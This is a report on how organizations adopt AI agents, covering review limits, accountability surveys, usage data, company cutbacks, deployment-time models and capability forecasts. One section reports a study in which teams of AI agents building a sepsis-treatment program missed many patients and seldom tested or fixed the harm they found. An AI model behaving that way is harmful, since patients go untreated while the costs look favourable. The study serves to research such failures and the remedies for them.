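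Checking limits how much work one person can delegate. Suppose a job would take a person eight hours, an agent finishes it in one, and checking it takes another hour. An employee can then check eight jobs in an eight-hour day, eight times what they could do alone. Unless they check less carefully, any further agent work waits in a queue, as it did for code reviewers. The heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least 71 hours of agent work on an average day in June 2026. If one of them spent a ten-hour day only checking, they would have about eight minutes for each hour of agent work.

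Some companies have staff look only at the doubtful cases. About 43% of leaders told KPMG that they override an AI output when its confidence or quality score falls below a limit, while a third said overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. Relying on a score is efficient if the agent is usually less confident when it is wrong, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls predictability. If the agent is equally confident when right and when wrong, staff end up reviewing cases almost at random.

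### Who answers for an error

Companies mostly assign responsibility for AI decisions to senior executives, who are far from the work. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 32% of leaders said the chief executive or executive committee was accountable for business decisions that AI informed or carried out, and 34% named another top executive. Only 14% named the head of a business unit, and 10% named a central AI committee. Senior executives can take the blame for an agent's mistakes, but they are unlikely to notice errors such as a misread invoice.

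*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

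Teams caught far fewer cases than single agents running the same model, at least with the most capable models. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A hospital therefore could not predict a team's behavior from tests of a single agent, or of the same team on a different task.

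Teams did worse than single agents in the sepsis task mainly because agents in teams kept to their own part. They were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher once the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. In the news task, these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

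Several common management remedies did not reliably help: having agents review each other's work, giving them a group chat, telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any file. When teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals for consulting clients, adding an independent ethics lead also raised their ethics scores above those of a single agent.

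The experiment was limited to Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' actions from the transcripts. The researchers treated a single agent's choice as the standard, although a single agent could also choose badly. The teams' missed cases saved money, so a manager who looked only at cost per patient would have preferred the teams.

Applying these results to a bank with hundreds of agents is an extrapolation, but the bank's structure would probably encourage the same failure. If each department runs its own agents, neither department is responsible for an error that begins in one and does damage in the other. The experiment suggests giving one person or agent responsibility for each process from start to finish, and testing all the agents in that process together. Making everyone responsible, or sending every concern up to a senior executive, would probably help less.

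A safety lead who can change anything needs the broadest access in the organization, which brings back the problem of permissions. A bank might prefer a lead who can read everything and stop any agent but cannot alter records. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that arrangement, and a lead who can only stop agents might come under pressure to stop as few as possible.

### Usage records and surveys

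Usage records show that a minority of people use agents heavily. Johnston and colleagues compared agent use in the weeks before 11 June 2026 among people with personal accounts, people whose employers paid for OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's own staff.

| | Personal accounts | Accounts paid for by organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
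| Codex's share of all text generated with Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The 63.3% figure overstates how widespread agents are, because an agent generates far more text than a chatbot. Among engineers in organizations, Codex produced 88.3% of all the text, but its share for the average engineer was 26.8%. Among legal staff, Codex produced 17.6% of all the text, and its share for the average person was 1.9%.

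People are also delegating longer tasks. The share of personal-account users who gave Codex at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI model estimated the durations, and the data came from a small sample of users who had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

The study's main comparisons are between types of account and kinds of job, so they can't show whether large employers use agents less deeply than small ones. Chatterji and colleagues, who did have data on company size, found that agents produced very little of the text from ChatGPT Enterprise up to March 2026. Agents may have overtaken chat in the next three months, but Johnston and colleagues' sample also includes customers on OpenAI's Business plan, which may explain part of the difference.

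Surveys show that many more companies now use agents, especially large ones. In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents whose organizations were scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. If setup cost were the main barrier, cheaper programming should have raised the share at smaller firms. Large companies may be ahead because they have more functions where they can start, or because they already have security teams and procedures for granting access. However, a company can be scaling agents in one function while few of its staff use them.

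Much of what companies call deployment is also quite early. KPMG's second-quarter figures for companies with at least $1 billion in revenue divide them by stage:

| Stage | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Exploring agents | 10% |
| Piloting agents | 35% |
| Scaling agents across several functions | 29% |
| Coordinating several agents across workflows | 18% |
| Developing or introducing multi-agent systems | 6% |

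KPMG's headline figure of 53% deploying agents matches the sum of the last three rows. The share was 55% in the previous quarter, a difference well within the margin of error for about 200 respondents. Blake reports that 62% of companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter. Industries differ widely. In the first quarter, 80% of technology companies were deploying agents, against 47% of banks. In the second, 52% of asset managers and private equity firms were running pilots and only 19% were deploying.

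KPMG and McKinsey sell advice on AI, and their survey respondents are mostly managers describing their own projects. OpenAI benefits if Codex looks popular, but its records count what people did. Together, the surveys and records suggest a pattern similar to the one for chatbots, in which large companies start early but most of their staff have not yet adopted the technology.

### Companies that cut back

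Some early adopters now run fewer agents than they first planned. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) draws on interviews with managers at four companies that had ranked highly in a Fortune survey for their use of agents. Salesforce, which sells business software, had cut its agents from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, who oversees the company's use of its own products. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting agents, then decided that it learned little from the count and began to look at whole business processes.

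The mining company Freeport-McMoRan was selective from the start about where to use agents, because its office procedures affect machines worth millions of dollars. It looked for work that was frequent, laborious and based on the kinds of data that agents handle well, and is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The best results so far are in sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. Over six months, agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other products.

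Adobe, another software company, redesigned the help desk for its more than 30,000 employees. Managers wanted to know whether the time saved led to anything useful, so the company measured more than how quickly agents closed requests. All four companies told Lazzaro that technical and business staff have to work together on a specific problem, which takes much longer than buying an agent.

These cases are useful but one-sided, since Lazzaro chose successful companies, and both Salesforce and Adobe sell agents. Cutting back is common elsewhere too. Nearly half of business leaders in KPMG's global survey said they had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits, according to Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026). That may reflect failure, or companies learning which work suits an agent, as Salesforce says it did. A survey that counts agents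 would show a decline either way, even if the few remaining agents did more work than the hundreds before them.

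## How long deployment takes: arguments and estimates

Estimates of how long organizations will take to put capable AI to work range from a year or two to several decades, partly because people disagree about what counts as finished. A large institution can give most of its staff a chatbot in one to two and a half years. Rebuilding its work around agents probably takes three to seven years, most of them spent redesigning one group of departments after another. AI laboratories are the exception because they use their own strongest models before anyone else can, so slow adoption at a bank or ministry need not slow AI research.

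### Fast, but not instant

In the early 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei placed himself between the view that AI takes forever to spread through the economy and the view that it improves itself and remakes the world almost at once, though he admitted he was caricaturing both. He expects what models can do to grow on a fast exponential curve, and the economy's use of them to follow another curve some way behind. His evidence was Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, then by another few billion in January 2026.

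His best example of the lag is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because developers can set it up very easily. Developers at large companies should have no technical reason to start later than those at start-ups, yet large companies are many months behind. The causes he mentioned include legal and security checks and small jobs, such as changing a permission or rewriting an old program that checks software before release. The AI can do the rewriting, but someone has to tell it to. Some large customers wanted the tool enough to take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process.

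Amodei guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later. He thought that lag could be as long as five years, but doubted it. Anthropic's spending suggests he takes the lag seriously. The company has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead. He said that if it ordered $1 trillion worth for the end of 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, nothing could keep it from going bankrupt, so it orders less.

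The revenue figure is the weak point because revenue can grow tenfold while most of the customers' departments work as before, if a minority of heavy users does most of the spending. Amodei also sells the product, and he expected revenue growth to slow.

### Whether slow uptake means missing ability

Patel answered that "diffusion is cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and a candidate may turn out badly. An AI can read a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it knows with other copies, and an employer that has vetted one copy has vetted them all. If AI could do the job, he argued, employers should find it easier to hire than a person.

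Patel's evidence came from his own podcast. He had spent years building AI tools for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and the models' work was perhaps a seven out of ten. He still hired people, because a person improves with feedback and learns an audience's taste over months. Amodei replied that coding agents don't need months on the job because they can read all of a company's code. Patel thought few other jobs have such a complete written record, which is consistent with the trouble agents have with unwritten procedures.

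The comparison with hiring overlooks the preparation employers have already done for new hires. A company hiring its 500th clerk has contracts, payroll, a training course and a supervisor in place, but it has none of these for its first AI agent. Limits in AI ability also can't explain why use varies so much among organizations with the same tool. In the Microsoft Copilot trial, it varied twelvefold between large firms.

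Patel has since changed his forecast but kept most of the argument. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought it was at least the better part of a decade away. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still argued that models are less productive because they learn poorly, noting that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't be his video editor. He now expects automated AI research to make models good at learning soon.

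### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's economic and social effects to be on the scale of electricity's, but to take decades. They separate inventing new AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) splits adoption in two. Individuals have to learn to use a product, and organizations and laws have to change, which often requires many parties to act together. Better models don't remove those limits. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

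Their most striking evidence concerns "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Nearly a year after these models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Similarly, the share of American doctors who reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

The same guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which weakens the first example. OpenAI removed that obstacle by changing its product, and users didn't have to learn anything. Some barriers that look like slow human habits may therefore be poor design, which companies can fix quickly. The forecast that deployment will take decades is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would be pretty much like 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045.

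They have since added conditions. In the guide, they concede that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" that happens, and argued that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organizational change will set the pace. Their statement of principles gives no estimate in years.

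### Adding up the steps

Better AI shortens the wait only if it speeds up the steps that hold up all the others. Suppose an institution with 60 departments wants agents to do part of the work in each. It has to approve the project, connect the agents to its records and then redesign the departments' work. Its specialists can handle ten departments at a time, so the redesign takes six rounds. The total time is

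T = A + C + N × R,

where A is the time for approval, C the time for connecting systems, N the number of rounds and R the length of each. A small firm goes through the same steps with a single round. A round has to be long enough for most of a department's staff to take up the new way of working, which tends to follow an S-curve.

| Months | Small firm | Large institution | Basis for the large institution |
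|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.5 | 4 | Levelpath's survey, where 16–20 weeks was the most common time |
| Connecting systems | 1 | 12 | Assumption |
| Redesign and spread | 1 × 3 = 3 | 6 × 6 = 36 | Assumption |
| Total | 4.5 | 52 | |

Only the four-month figure comes from data, and the survey behind it didn't separate large buyers from small ones. All the small firm's figures are assumptions. The length of a round matters most. If each round took a year instead of six months, the institution would need 88 months instead of 52. Six months may be too short, since a mid-sized software company with a public target and keen staff took ten months to double its output of code changes. On the other hand, 52 months is close to the five years that Bresnahan thought early adopters of business computing typically needed.

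Agents change the total less than one might expect.

| Change at the large institution | Total months | Share spent on redesign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 69% |
| Connecting systems takes half as long | 46 | 78% |
| Connecting systems takes no time | 40 | 90% |
| Connecting takes half as long, and rounds last four months | 34 | 71% |
| Twice as many departments in each round | 34 | 53% |

Google's developers estimated that a language model halved the time their code migrations took, which gives the second row some support. But even if agents could connect every system overnight, the institution would still need more than three years. Doubling the number of departments in each round saves as much time as halving the connection time and shortening every round by a third. But it requires twice as many people who understand both the work and the technology, and such people are scarce.

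Overlapping steps also shortens deployment. If connecting the first ten departments takes only three months, the institution can start redesigning those departments while it connects the rest, and the total falls to 43 months. After that, connecting the remaining systems faster saves no time unless one of them is delaying a round. If each round needs its own four-month security review, starting each review after the previous round ends would add 20 months, while starting it during that round would add none.

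On these assumptions, a large institution takes a little over four years, which is near the upper limit of Amodei's range and far short of decades. His range covers a different period, from when a much stronger AI exists to when revenue arrives. Adding factors that the model leaves out brings the estimate closer to the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If institutions start at various times over ten years, the last will finish more than 14 years after the first began. Any that need a new law first will take longer.

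### Starting with a separate unit

An institution can avoid most of the redesign by using agents only in a new unit. A bank might open an online service whose procedures it writes for agents from the start. If approval still takes four months, connecting the service to the bank's records takes three, and designing and staffing it takes six, the service opens after 13 months. The bank that redesigns its existing departments finishes its first round after 22.

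But the new unit starts with only a small share of the bank's business. If that share is 5% and doubles every year, it reaches half after another 40 months, or 53 in total. A bank that redesigns its departments round by round converts half of them in 34 months. To match that, the new unit's share would have to grow about 3.7-fold each year. A bank can move its existing customers to the new unit, while an independent start-up has to win them, but the bank may hesitate to shrink its profitable branches, as incumbents often have.

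A separate unit therefore lets a large institution start using AI and learn from it quickly, but changes the rest of the institution only slowly. If a large bank is running agents in a new subsidiary, the rest of the bank may be more than a year behind.

### Three dated rollouts

Three large organizations offer rough tests of the model. The first two tests involve general assistants, which staff can use without changing records or procedures, so deployment time should depend only on approval and spread.

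JPMorganChase released its own assistant about 20 months after ChatGPT appeared and had 200,000 users eight months later, so the whole process took at most 28 months. The model's four months for approval is far too short here because Levelpath's figure describes a purchase, and the bank built its own product.

The Pentagon opened its chatbot platform about five months after signing contracts with AI companies, and took nine more months to reach over half of its workforce. The total of about 14 months excludes some of the approval process, which must have come before the contracts. Average use was light, so the platform was widely available more than routinely used.

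The Maven targeting system is the hardest test, because it changes how staff choose targets. It was in development for almost nine years before the war in Iran, about twice the model's estimate of 52 months. Part of that time was spent waiting for better AI and changing suppliers, so nine years overstates how long deployment would take with today's AI. But the redesign was still incomplete in 2026, because the military relied on its old target database.

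These cases support a short timeline for assistants and a much longer one for systems that change the work itself. They don't test the number or length of the rounds, which matter most to the total. They also probably make deployment look faster than it is, since organizations tend to announce successful rollouts and seldom report when they abandoned failed ones. A proper test would need the date each department stopped using its old procedure.

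### Laboratories that use their own models

AI laboratories can skip much of this wait. They have no supplier to negotiate with, their work is already in code and text, and their staff understand the tools. Even OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff adopted its agent within months. Patel reports that among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day in early summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude "led" more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

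To study whether AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Early that year, Amodei had estimated the speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20%, though he was measuring something slightly different.

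The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

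Slow uptake elsewhere could still hold the laboratories back. Customers' payments help fund the computing that research needs, and Amodei's fear of ordering too much of it shows how closely computing and revenue are linked. Slow adoption would also delay research if models need feedback from real offices and hospitals to improve. *Lab vs. Life*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, asks whether human-level AI can be developed in an "ivory tower" at all.

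Some evidence goes against the second possibility. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, which they can do inside the lab. But the comparison covers only the first stage, and later training on office tasks may depend more on outside experts. AI research also includes open-ended work that agents do badly. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents.

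### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which could automate all white-collar work, will exist before 2028.

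These are forecasts of what AI could do, and they don't predict when banks or ministries will use it. If AI of the second kind arrived at the end of 2027 and a large institution began its approvals that day, it would finish in the spring of 2032 under the model's assumptions. An institution that had already connected its systems and approved smaller uses could finish much sooner.

The capability forecasts are uncertain too. METR's assessment implied that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by 1.7 times. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. Its older predictions had erred the other way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

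Others who take rapid progress seriously are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and separates the time until such a system exists from the time until it affects the physical world. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

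If the faster forecasts are right, the timeline model will be least reliable when it matters most. An AI better than any expert could write the new procedures, train the staff and argue the case to managers, so six months a round might be far too long. This is the strongest form of Patel's reply to Amodei. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that regulators still have to give permission, departments have to agree on who is responsible, and people can refuse even when the case is better argued.
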